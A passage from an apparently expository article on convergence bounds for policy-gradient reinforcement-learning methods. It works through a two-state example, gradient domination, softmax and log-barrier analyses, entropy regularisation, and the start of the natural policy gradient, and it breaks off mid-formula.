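# Approximation Error and Sample Complexity in Convergence Bounds for Policy-Gradient Methods

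## Markov decision processes, policies and policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn to make sequences of decisions from trial and reward. A policy is a decision rule that assigns a probability to each action available in the current situation, and adjustable numerical parameters determine those probabilities. The method runs the policy, estimates how the expected total reward would change if each parameter moved a little, and moves the parameters in the direction that increases the reward. Engineers have applied this kind of direct search to robots, arcade games, inventory control and the stationing of ambulances. Many such problems have far more situations than a computer can list, so the policy has fewer parameters than there are situations, and the set of policies those parameters can represent (the policy class) may leave out the best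 one.

For policy-gradient methods with a limited policy class, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) bounds the shortfall from optimal performance by the sum of three errors. Optimisation error shrinks with more updates, and estimation error shrinks with more samples. Approximation error comes from the limits of the policy class, so neither more updates nor more samples remove it.

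### States, actions and values

The standard model is the discounted Markov decision process. It has a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0\le\gamma<1$, and a distribution $\mu$ from which the starting state comes. At each step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)$, collects $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from a given state, and the action value $Q$ is the same quantity when the agent takes some fixed action first and follows the policy afterwards:

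$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's own average in that state. The visitation distribution records where the policy spends its time, with later steps counting for less:

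$$d^\pi_\mu(s)=(1-\gamma)\Big(\Pr(s_0=s)+\gamma\Pr(s_1=s)+\gamma^2\Pr(s_2=s)+\cdots\Big),$$

where the probabilities are those of a run that starts from $\mu$ and follows $\pi$.

Equivalently, if a run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, $d^\pi_\mu$ is the distribution of the state in which it stops. The first term alone gives $d^\pi_\mu(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$, an inequality that many proofs use. The notation $V^\pi(\mu)$ means the average of $V^\pi(s)$ over starting states drawn from $\mu$. Theorems often concern a policy trained from one starting distribution, $\mu$, and evaluated on another, $\rho$.

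Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning* that at least one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. The optimality gap of a learned policy $\pi$ against a comparator $\pi^\star$ is $V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)$. The comparator is often, but not always, this optimal policy.

A two-state example from Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, illustrates these ideas. The states are $s_L$ and $s_R$, and the actions L and R take the agent to the left or right state. The original example assigns a cost of 1 to staying left, 0 to staying right and 2 to switching. To keep rewards between 0 and 1, we define the reward as one minus half the cost, so staying right earns 1, staying left earns ½ and switching earns 0. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients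 for Restricted Policy Classes*, set $\gamma=0.8$ and start in $s_L$ with probability 0.6 and in $s_R$ with probability 0.4, and we use the same values here.

The policy that always plays L earns 0.5 at every step from $s_L$, so its value there is $0.5/(1-0.8)=2.5$. From $s_R$, it earns 0 on the first step and moves to $s_L$, so its value is $0.8\times2.5=2$. Playing R once in $s_R$ and then returning to the policy gives $1+0.8\times2=2.6$, an advantage of 0.6. The remaining entries are computed in the same way.

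| Policy | State | $V$ | $Q$ of L | $Q$ of R | $A$ of L | $A$ of R | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always L | $s_L$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.92 |
| always L | $s_R$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| always R | $s_L$ | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.12 |
| always R | $s_R$ | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | −1.8 | 0 | 0.88 |

No action has a positive advantage under "always R", so that policy is optimal. Its average value over the starting states is $0.6\times4+0.4\times5=4.4$. The average value of "always L" is 2.3, so its optimality gap is 2.1.

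### Four ways to parametrise a policy

The simplest choice is the direct parametrisation $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\theta_{s,a}$, in which each parameter is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The parameters for each state must be non-negative and sum to one, so a gradient step usually needs a projection back onto the probability simplex.

The other three avoid the constraint by passing a score $f_\theta(s,a)$ through a softmax:

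$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp f_\theta(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp f_\theta(s,a')}.$$

In the tabular softmax class, the score of each state-action pair is a separate free parameter, $f_\theta(s,a)=\theta_{s,a}$. In the log-linear class, the score is a weighted sum of $d$ given features, $f_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi_{s,a}$, where $d$ is usually much smaller than the number of state-action pairs. In the neural softmax class, a neural network with weights $\theta$ computes the score.

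A class is complete if it can express every policy or come arbitrarily close to it. The direct parametrisation and the tabular softmax are complete, although the softmax reaches a deterministic policy only in the limit, as parameters go to infinity. Training usually moves toward this limit because some optimal policy is deterministic. Log-linear and neural classes are in general incomplete. In the two-state example, suppose the only feature is 1 for action R and 0 for action L. The resulting log-linear policy plays R with the same probability $p=e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$ in both states. The class can come arbitrarily close to the optimal policy, "always R", but not to "play L in $s_L$ and R in $s_R$".

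### The policy gradient theorem

To climb, the method needs the gradient of $V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)$ with respect to $\theta$. This looks awkward, because changing the policy changes which states the agent visits, and the agent may not know the transition probabilities. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, showed that the gradient has a form that avoids the difficulty:

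$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}_\mu}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

The derivation is short. Start from $V(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)Q(s,a)$ and apply the product rule. The rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of $Q(s,a)$ is just $\gamma$ times the expected gradient of $V$ at the next state:

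$$\nabla V(s)=\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla V(s')\big].$$

Substituting this equation into itself repeatedly gives a sum over the states the policy visits, where the state $s$ visited at step $t$ contributes $\gamma^t\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)Q(s,a)$. In expectation, the weights on each state $s$ add up to $d^{\pi_\theta}_\mu(s)/(1-\gamma)$. Writing $\nabla\pi$ as $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ completes the proof.

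The formula contains no derivative of the visitation distribution, and both expectations are over the states and actions of the current policy, so the agent can estimate the gradient by running that policy and averaging. Kakade, in *The Provable Effectiveness of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, lists this among the main reasons for the methods' popularity. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the score function. For softmax policies, its average over the policy's own actions is zero in every state, so $A$ can replace $Q$ without changing the gradient. This fails under the direct parametrisation, because setting $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\theta_{s,a}$ does not by itself force the probabilities to sum to one.

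### The performance difference lemma

The policy gradient theorem describes infinitesimal changes. Comparing two policies that may be far apart takes a different identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. For any policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$V^{\pi}(\mu)-V^{\pi'}(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi}_\mu}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^{\pi'}(s,a)\big].$$

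For the proof, write $U$ for the value function $V^{\pi'}$ and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. Follow $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$ and look at the sum $\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\gamma U(s_{t+1})-U(s_t)\big)$. Consecutive terms cancel and only $-U(s_0)$ survives, since values are bounded and $\gamma^t$ goes to zero. Hence

$$V^\pi(s_0)-U(s_0)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big(r_t-U(s_t)+\gamma U(s_{t+1})\big)\Big].$$

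Given $s_t$ and $a_t$, the expected value of $r_t+\gamma U(s_{t+1})$ is $Q^{\pi'}(s_t,a_t)$, so each bracket has conditional mean $A^{\pi'}(s_t,a_t)$. Grouping the discounted terms by state turns the sum into an expectation under $d^\pi$, and averaging over $s_0\sim\mu$ gives the lemma.

Now check it on the example, with "always R" as $\pi$ and "always L" as $\pi'$. The visits come from "always R" (0.12 and 0.88), the advantages from "always L" (−0.9 and 0.6):

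$$5\times\big(0.12\times(-0.9)+0.88\times0.6\big)=5\times0.42=2.1,$$

which is exactly $4.4-2.3$.

The lemma is an equality that holds for any two policies, and almost every convergence bound for these methods begins from it. The difficulty is that the lemma averages the learned policy's advantages over the states the comparator visits, while a learner collects data from the states it visits itself. In the example, "always L" spends 8% of its discounted time in the right-hand state, where it could improve, and the optimal policy spends 88% there.

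### Why climbing the gradient may not reach the top

Consider again the one-parameter class that plays R with probability $p$ in both states, now with the endpoints 0 and 1 included. Whatever the current state, the next one is $s_R$ with probability $p$. The expected reward on every step after the first is therefore $p^2+\tfrac12(1-p)^2$. Adding the first step, where the expected reward is $0.4p+0.3(1-p)$, gives the value in closed form:

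$$V(p)=2.3-3.9\,p+6\,p^2.$$

This is an upward-opening parabola with its minimum at $p=0.325$. Gradient ascent from any smaller $p$ stops at $p=0$, where the objective is 2.1 below its maximum, even though the class contains the optimal policy at $p=1$. From any larger $p$, it reaches the optimal policy.

The policy gradient theorem explains the slope of −3.9 at $p=0$. It uses the same two advantages as the performance difference lemma did, with the visits of "always L" as weights:

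$$5\times\big(0.92\times(-0.9)+0.08\times0.6\big)=-3.9.$$

The gradient and the optimality gap thus combine the same advantages but have opposite signs, only because they weight them differently. DeWeese and Qu call the gradient myopic for a related reason. Near $p=0$, a run with two or more R moves has probability of order $p^2$ or less, so the first derivative at zero reflects only single deviations. Moving right once and then returning incurs the switching penalty twice and gains nothing. The benefit of going right and staying there appears in the $6p^2$ term.

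Gradient ascent does not get stuck at "always L" if the policy class is complete. Suppose the policy plays R with probability $p_L$ in the left state and with a separate probability $p_R$ in the right state. At "always L" the slope in $p_L$ is $5\times0.92\times(-0.9)=-4.14$ and the slope in $p_R$ is $5\times0.08\times0.6=0.24$. Gradient ascent therefore leaves $p_L$ at zero and raises $p_R$. Once $p_R$ passes 0.75, the right state is valuable enough that the slope in $p_L$ also turns positive. With a single shared parameter, the slope is the sum of the two, $-3.90$, so gradient ascent stays at "always L". Bhandari and Russo attribute this failure to the shared-parameter class not being closed under policy improvement. The best one-step response to "always L" is to play L on the left and R on the right, which that class cannot express.

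Completeness does not make the problem concave. A concave function's value at the midpoint of any segment is at least the average of its values at the two ends. In the direct parametrisation, the ends of the line $p_L=p_R=p$ have values 2.3 and 4.4, which average 3.35, but the midpoint has value 1.85. The value is not concave under the tabular softmax either. Parameters that give $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$ in both states yield values of 1.97 and 3.65, while the parameters halfway between them give $p=0.5$ and the same 1.85. In general, a policy's value depends on products of probabilities at successive steps, and products are not concave.

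For smooth functions that are not concave, a standard result guarantees that after $T$ steps of gradient ascent with exact gradients and a suitable step size, the smallest gradient norm so far is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$. The method therefore approaches a stationary point, where no small move improves the objective to first order. The guarantee does not bound how far that point lies below the best policy, and in the example $p=0.325$ is stationary but is the worst policy in the class. Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that a version of policy iteration with any differentiable function approximator converges to a locally optimal policy, and the general theory mostly went no further for the next two decades. Bhandari and Russo reviewed it and found almost no guarantees on the quality of the stationary points.

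There were exceptions for problems with special structure. In 2014 Scherrer and Geist bounded the quality of local optima when the policy class is convex. In 2018 Fazel and colleagues proved that gradient descent over linear policies finds the global optimum in linear-quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, even though that objective is also nonconvex. Their proof relied on closed-form expressions specific to the problem.

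### The 2019 paper and its three questions

Alekh Agarwal, Sham Kakade, Jason Lee and Gaurav Mahajan released their paper as a preprint in August 2019, at about the same time as Bhandari and Russo's work. They studied whether and how fast policy-gradient methods reach a globally optimal policy when the policy class is rich enough, how approximation error affects the methods when the class is restricted, and how the methods behave with finitely many samples. For complete classes, their analysis uses gradient domination, a property by which a small gradient implies a small optimality gap if the starting distribution covers the right states. For restricted classes, it uses the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of the score function with itself.

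*Optimality and Approximation with Policy Gradient Methods in Markov Decision Processes* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) appeared as a three-page version in the proceedings of the 2020 Conference on Learning Theory. The full 76-page paper came out in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021 under a new title, with the subtitle *Optimality, Approximation, and Distribution Shift*. The addition of "Distribution Shift" reflects a change in emphasis. The 2020 abstract states the results for restricted policy classes in terms of the quality of the starting distribution, while the 2021 abstract emphasizes a formal link to supervised learning under distribution shift, in which a predictor fitted on one distribution of cases has to perform on another.

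## Exact gradients with one parameter per state and action

If the policy class is complete and the algorithm computes exact gradients from known rewards and transition probabilities, approximation error and estimation error are zero, and only optimisation error remains. How fast this error shrinks depends largely on coverage, meaning how much weight the starting distribution $\mu$ puts on the states that a good policy visits.

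### Gradient domination

A function satisfies gradient domination if, at every point, its distance below the global maximum is at most a constant times some measure of how steeply it can rise from there. This measure is zero at a stationary point, so every stationary point is a global maximum, even if the function is not concave. The idea goes back to Polyak in 1963.

For the direct parametrisation, a natural measure of steepness is the first-order gain from moving in a straight line toward some other policy $\bar\pi$:

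$$G(\pi)=\max_{\bar\pi}\;(\bar\pi-\pi)\cdot\nabla_\pi V^\pi(\mu).$$

Agarwal and colleagues prove that for every policy $\pi$, every training distribution $\mu$ and every evaluation distribution $\rho$,

$$V^\star(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}\;G(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\,G(\pi),\qquad D=\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The distribution mismatch coefficient $D$ is the largest ratio, across states, of the optimal policy's share of time in a state to that state's starting probability. The proof has five steps.

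1. The performance difference lemma gives the gap exactly, as $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)\sum_a\pi^\star(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)$.
2. Replacing the optimal policy's action in each state by the action with the largest advantage can only raise the sum. The bound becomes $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a)$.
3. Multiply and divide each term by $d^\pi_\mu(s)$, the share of time the current policy spends in $s$, and pull the largest ratio out of the sum. This is legitimate because $\max_aA^\pi(s,a)$ is never negative: the advantages average to zero under $\pi$, so they cannot all be below zero.
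4. The sum that remains is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\max_aA^\pi(s,a)$, and it equals $G(\pi)$. The maximising $\bar\pi$ plays the best action in each state. Subtracting $\pi$ from $\bar\pi$ changes nothing, since $\pi$ has average advantage zero, and replacing $A$ by $Q$ changes nothing, since $\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ sums to zero. The result is the inner product with the gradient, whose entries are $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}d^\pi_\mu(s)Q^\pi(s,a)$.
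5. The inequality $d^\pi_\mu(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ replaces the current policy's visits, which change during training, by the fixed distribution $\mu$. This costs the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Step 3 uses coverage, and step 4 uses completeness, because $\bar\pi$ must be free to choose its action separately in each state. In the two-state example, if $\pi$ is "always L", the only positive advantage is 0.6, for playing R in $s_R$, so $G=5\times0.08\times0.6=0.24$. The optimal policy spends 88% of its time in $s_R$, which has starting probability 0.4, so $D=2.2$ and the bound is $\frac{2.2}{0.2}\times0.24=2.64$. The true gap is 2.1. The whole difference comes from step 2, which replaces the optimal policy's action in $s_L$, with advantage −0.9, with one whose advantage is zero. Step 4 fails for the shared-parameter class because that class does not contain the maximising $\bar\pi$.

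### Projected gradient ascent

Projected gradient ascent adds $\eta$ times the gradient to the table of probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid table. With step size $\eta=(1-\gamma)^3/(2\gamma|\mathcal A|)$, Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2019 that the best policy found in $T$ updates is within $\epsilon$ of optimal whenever

$$T>\frac{64\,\gamma\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\epsilon^2}\,D^2.$$

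The bound on $T$ comes from multiplying three quantities. The first is the steepness, which falls like $\sqrt{\beta\Delta_0/T}$ by standard theory for smooth functions. Here $\beta=2\gamma|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)^3$ bounds how fast the gradient can change, and $\Delta_0\le1/(1-\gamma)$ is the initial gap. The second is the distance between two policies, which can be up to $2\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$. It is needed because the steepness is measured over moves of unit length, and it brings in the number of states. The third is the factor $D/(1-\gamma)$ from the lemma. Squaring the product and solving for $T$ gives the sixth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

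These are worst-case counts and can be very loose. For the two-state example and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 1.5 billion updates. The algorithm reaches the optimal policy in a little over 3,000 updates when started from "always L" with the same step size of 0.0025.

### A chain where the gradient vanishes

When $\mu$ misses the important states, $D$ can be infinite, and the bound then gives no guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues use a chain of states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_{H+1}$ to show that this problem is not just an artefact of the proof. Every run starts in $s_0$, which leads to $s_1$. Each of $s_1,\dots,s_H$ has four actions, of which $a_1$ moves one state to the right and the other three move one to the left. Only $s_{H+1}$ gives a reward, which is 1 per step forever. The discount factor is $\gamma=H/(H+1)$, so the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is about the length of the chain.

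A policy that plays $a_1$ with probability at most ¼ in every state drifts left, and its chance of getting $k$ states further to the right shrinks geometrically with $k$. For $H=20$ and probabilities of exactly ¼, solving the value equations gives a value of about $5\times10^{-9}$ from $s_0$, compared with 7.5 for the policy that always plays $a_1$. The gradient at the ¼ policy has norm about $10^{-7}$, because raising the probability of $a_1$ in one state helps only on runs that get through all the other states. With the step size from the theorem above, one update would change a probability by less than $10^{-12}$.

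The general result also covers higher derivatives. All derivatives up to order $H/(40\log 2H)-1$ have norm at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, while the gap is at least about $(H+1)/8$. The constants are crude, and the bound covers even the first derivative only once $H$ reaches about 560. But the range of orders covered grows with $H$, which matters for optimisation theory because some algorithms use second or higher derivatives to escape saddle points (flat places that are not maxima), and on a long chain those derivatives are negligible too.

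The example therefore rules out any proof of global optimality based on a small gradient alone, without a condition on coverage. It is consistent with the lemma because the starting distribution puts all its weight on $s_0$, so $D$ is infinite, and even the sharper ratio $\max_s d^{\pi^\star}(s)/d^\pi(s)$ is at least of order $4^H$. Algorithms that deliberately seek out rarely visited states, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the chain with polynomially many samples, so the problem is not hard in itself. If runs started in a uniformly random state, $D$ would be at most $H+2$ and projected ascent would have a polynomial guarantee on the same chain.

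### Why a small softmax gradient can mislead

The softmax needs no projection, but its gradient carries an additional factor. With $\pi$ short for $\pi_\theta$, the entry for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$g_{s,a}=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\;A^{\pi}(s,a)\;d^{\pi}_\mu(s)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ makes the gradient entry for a good action tiny whenever the policy rarely plays it. The policy must therefore keep enough probability on good actions, in addition to covering every state.

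Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give a one-state example in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Three actions have rewards 5, 4 and 4, and the policy chooses them with probabilities $2\delta$, $\tfrac12-2\delta$ and $\tfrac12$. The expected reward is $1-2\delta$ below the best, but the norm of the gradient is at most $3\delta$. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the gradient also goes to zero while the gap approaches 1, so no version of gradient domination with a fixed constant can hold for the softmax, even with a single state.

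Agarwal and colleagues prove that plain softmax ascent nevertheless converges to the optimal value for step sizes up to $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, provided $\mu$ gives every state positive probability. Each update raises the value of every state, so the values converge and the gradient goes to zero. If some action still had a positive advantage in the limit, the gradient formula implies that its probability would go to zero. But its parameter would keep rising, so its probability could vanish only if another action's parameter grew without bound. The gradient entries for each state add up to zero, which keeps the sum of that state's parameters constant, so some other parameter would have to fall without bound. The rest of the proof shows that gradient ascent cannot produce this pattern.

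The argument gives no rate, and its authors conjectured that convergence is exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states. They also left open whether $\mu$ must cover every state, and Mei and colleagues showed that in general it must. In their counterexample, each state leads only back to itself, so a state with zero starting probability never contributes to the gradient, and the policy there never improves.

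### The log barrier

One repair is to add a penalty that becomes infinite as any action's probability approaches zero. Up to a constant, the new objective is

$$L_\lambda(\theta)=V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)+\lambda\,B(\theta),$$

where $B(\theta)$ is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over all state-action pairs. The penalty adds one term to each entry $g_{s,a}$ of the softmax gradient, which becomes

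$$g_{s,a}+\lambda\,\frac{1/|\mathcal A|-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{|\mathcal S|}.$$

Suppose the gradient has norm at most $\lambda/(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$, and take any action with a non-negative advantage. The first term is then non-negative, so the second is at most $\lambda/(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$. Rearranging gives $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\ge1/(2|\mathcal A|)$. Because of this lower bound, we can divide by $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ and solve for the advantage, which is at most $2\lambda/(\mu(s)|\mathcal S|)$. By the performance difference lemma, the gap is at most $2\lambda D/(1-\gamma)$.

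With $\lambda=\epsilon(1-\gamma)/(2D)$ the gap is at most $\epsilon$, and Agarwal and colleagues' count for the best policy found is

$$T\ge 320\left(\frac{D\,|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^2.$$

This exceeds the count for projected ascent by a factor of order $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$, because the gradient has to fall below a threshold that shrinks as $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ grows. The recipe also requires $D$, which depends on the unknown optimal policy. An upper bound such as $1/\min_s\mu(s)$ can replace $D$, but this increases the number of updates.

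### How slow plain softmax ascent can be

Mei and colleagues supplied the missing rate in 2020. In place of a fixed constant, they let the constant depend on the current policy:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)\big\|\ge\frac{\min_s\pi_\theta(a^\star(s)\mid s)}{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}\,\max_s d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)/d^{\pi_\theta}_\mu(s)}\big(V^\star(\rho)-V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)\big),$$

where $a^\star(s)$ is the optimal action. Because the objective is smooth, each update improves it by at least a constant times the squared gradient norm, and so by at least a constant times the squared gap. A gap $\delta$ that shrinks by $C\delta^2$ per step is at most of order $1/(Ct)$ after $t$ steps. The asymptotic theorem guarantees that the smallest probability of an optimal action along the whole run, $c$, is positive. The result is

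$$V^\star(\rho)-V^{(t)}(\rho)\le\frac{16\,|\mathcal S|\,D_\mu^2}{c^2(1-\gamma)^6\,t}\cdot\frac{1}{\min_s\mu(s)},$$

with $D_\mu$ the mismatch coefficient for runs that start from $\mu$. The same paper proves that no faster power of $t$ is possible for this method: in any Markov decision process with a positive gap $\Delta$ between the optimal action values and the next best, the shortfall is eventually at least $(1-\gamma)^5\Delta^2/(12t)$.

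In terms of $\epsilon$, $1/\epsilon$ updates is better than the log barrier's $1/\epsilon^2$. But the constant $c$ depends on the algorithm's path and can be very small. With one state and rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, Mei and colleagues started from the probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) and came close to the optimum within 100 updates. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the algorithm first moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. When there is only one state, a uniform starting policy avoids this problem, and the gap after $t$ updates is at most $5K^2/t$ for $K$ actions.

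With many states, uniform initialisation does not help. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state, a uniform starting distribution, a uniform initial policy and exact gradients. For $\gamma>0.96$, step sizes $\eta<(1-\gamma)^2/5$ and at least order $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ states, softmax ascent needs at least

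$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Since the start is uniform, $D$ is at most $|\mathcal S|$, so poor coverage of states is not the cause.

Convergence is slow because the states form a chain in which learning each one depends on the earlier ones. In each main state, one action gives a reward of about ½ and ends the run. The optimal action gives no immediate reward but leads to the previous state in the chain, which is worth nearly 1 under optimal play. Until the algorithm has learned to act well in the earlier states, the optimal action looks like the worst choice, and softmax ascent keeps lowering its probability. By the time the earlier states improve, that probability is so small that the gradient can raise it only very slowly. Li and colleagues show that the time needed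 to learn each state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two states earlier. The chain's length is proportional to the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, so these powers compound into an exponent that grows exponentially with the horizon.

This confirms the 2019 conjecture and shows that the slow convergence comes from the constant $c$ in the $1/t$ bound. The lower bound describes a worst case with very many states. At $\gamma=0.99$, the condition on $|\mathcal S|$ requires some multiple of $10^{12}$ states. The monograph *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents both the asymptotic theorem and the exponential lower bound as the basic facts about plain softmax ascent. The natural policy gradient with the same tabular softmax avoids this problem, and its rate depends on neither the number of states nor $D$.

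### Entropy regularisation

Practitioners more often add an entropy bonus than a log barrier. The bonus is $\tau$ times the discounted sum of $-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, and it rewards policies that spread probability across actions. It penalizes concentrated policies much less than the barrier does, because entropy always lies between 0 and $\log|\mathcal A|$, while the barrier grows without limit as an action's probability approaches 0. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues could not extend their proof to entropy. They asked whether a polynomial rate was achievable with entropy, and suspected that a rate polynomial in every problem quantity was not.

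Mei and colleagues proved that softmax ascent on the entropy-regularised objective converges at a linear rate, so the gap shrinks like $e^{-Ct}$. The gradient norm is now at least proportional to the square root of the gap. Its square is therefore at least proportional to the gap itself, and each update removes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The entropy term also keeps every action's probability above a positive floor throughout the run.

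The fast convergence is to the optimum of the regularised objective, which differs from the original one. The bonus is at most $\tau\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, so the regularised optimum falls short of the true one by at most that amount. With one state, the regularised optimum is the softmax of the rewards divided by $\tau$. For rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and $\tau=0.1$, it plays the best action 73% of the time and loses 0.027 in expected reward. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the loss but weakens the effect that speeds up convergence. For the one-state case, Mei and colleagues propose running the regularised method first and then switching the bonus off, but their bound on the length of the first phase grows like $e^{1/\tau}$. They left a gradually decaying bonus in general Markov decision processes as an open problem.

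The linear rate also leaves part of the 2019 question open. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, point out that Mei and colleagues' bound does not fully specify how the number of updates depends on the numbers of states and actions and on the horizon. The theorem establishes fast convergence in $t$ for each fixed problem, but not whether the total number of updates is polynomial in the size of the problem.

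### Continuous states and actions

The proofs so far need a separate parameter for each state-action pair, which is impossible when states or actions are continuous. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the linear rate to log-linear policies on general state spaces and compact action spaces. It measures entropy relative to a fixed reference distribution over actions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and studies gradient flow, the continuous-time limit of gradient ascent as the step size goes to zero.

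The main assumption is that, for every policy in a broad class, the regularised action value is a linear function of the features plus a term that depends only on the state. The gradient then equals a matrix times the difference between the current parameters and those that represent the current action values. If the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix stays above zero along the flow, the gap shrinks exponentially.

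In the tabular proof, the lower bound on action probabilities comes from treating each state's parameters separately. Here every parameter affects many states, so Chen and colleagues use the divergence instead. When the parameters grow in some direction, a log-linear policy concentrates on the actions that score highest in that direction. If those actions have zero probability under the reference distribution, the divergence grows without bound. The regularised objective improves throughout the flow, so the parameters stay bounded and the eigenvalue stays positive.

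Trigonometric functions and Bernstein polynomials satisfy the condition on the features, but piecewise-linear "hat" functions can fail it. In one example with actions in $[0,1]$, a third of all actions tie for the highest score, and the divergence levels off at $\log3$. Finite action sets fail the condition for the same reason, since every action has positive reference probability. The theorem therefore complements the tabular result but does not contain it. It also assumes exact gradients and features that represent the action values exactly, and its rate depends on the initial parameters.

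## The natural gradient as a regression problem

Each entry of the softmax gradient scales an action's advantage by the probability that the policy plays the action and by the share of time the policy spends in the state, neither of which reflects how good the action is. The natural policy gradient (NPG) cancels both factors. It can equivalently be described as a least-squares fit of the advantages, and the theory of limited policy classes and finite samples starts from that description.

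### The Fisher information matrix

Gradient ascent moves in the direction that raises the value most per unit of distance in parameter space, so the direction depends on how we measure distance. Suppose we write a parameter $\theta$ as $c\varphi$ and train $\varphi$ instead. The gradient with respect to $\varphi$ is $c$ times larger, and each change in $\varphi$ moves $\theta$ by $c$ times as much, so the same step size moves $\theta$ by $c^2$ times as much. With $c=10$, the policy changes a hundred times faster, although the set of policies is the same.

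Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, measured distance by how much the action probabilities change. For a small parameter change $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new action distributions in state $s$ is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top F_s(\theta)\,\delta$, where $F_s(\theta)$ is the average outer product of the score function with itself. Averaging over the states that the policy visits gives the Fisher information matrix:

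$$F_\rho(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho}\big[F_s(\theta)\big],\qquad F_s(\theta)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\psi\,\psi^\top\big],\qquad \psi=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The NPG update multiplies the gradient by the pseudoinverse of this matrix:

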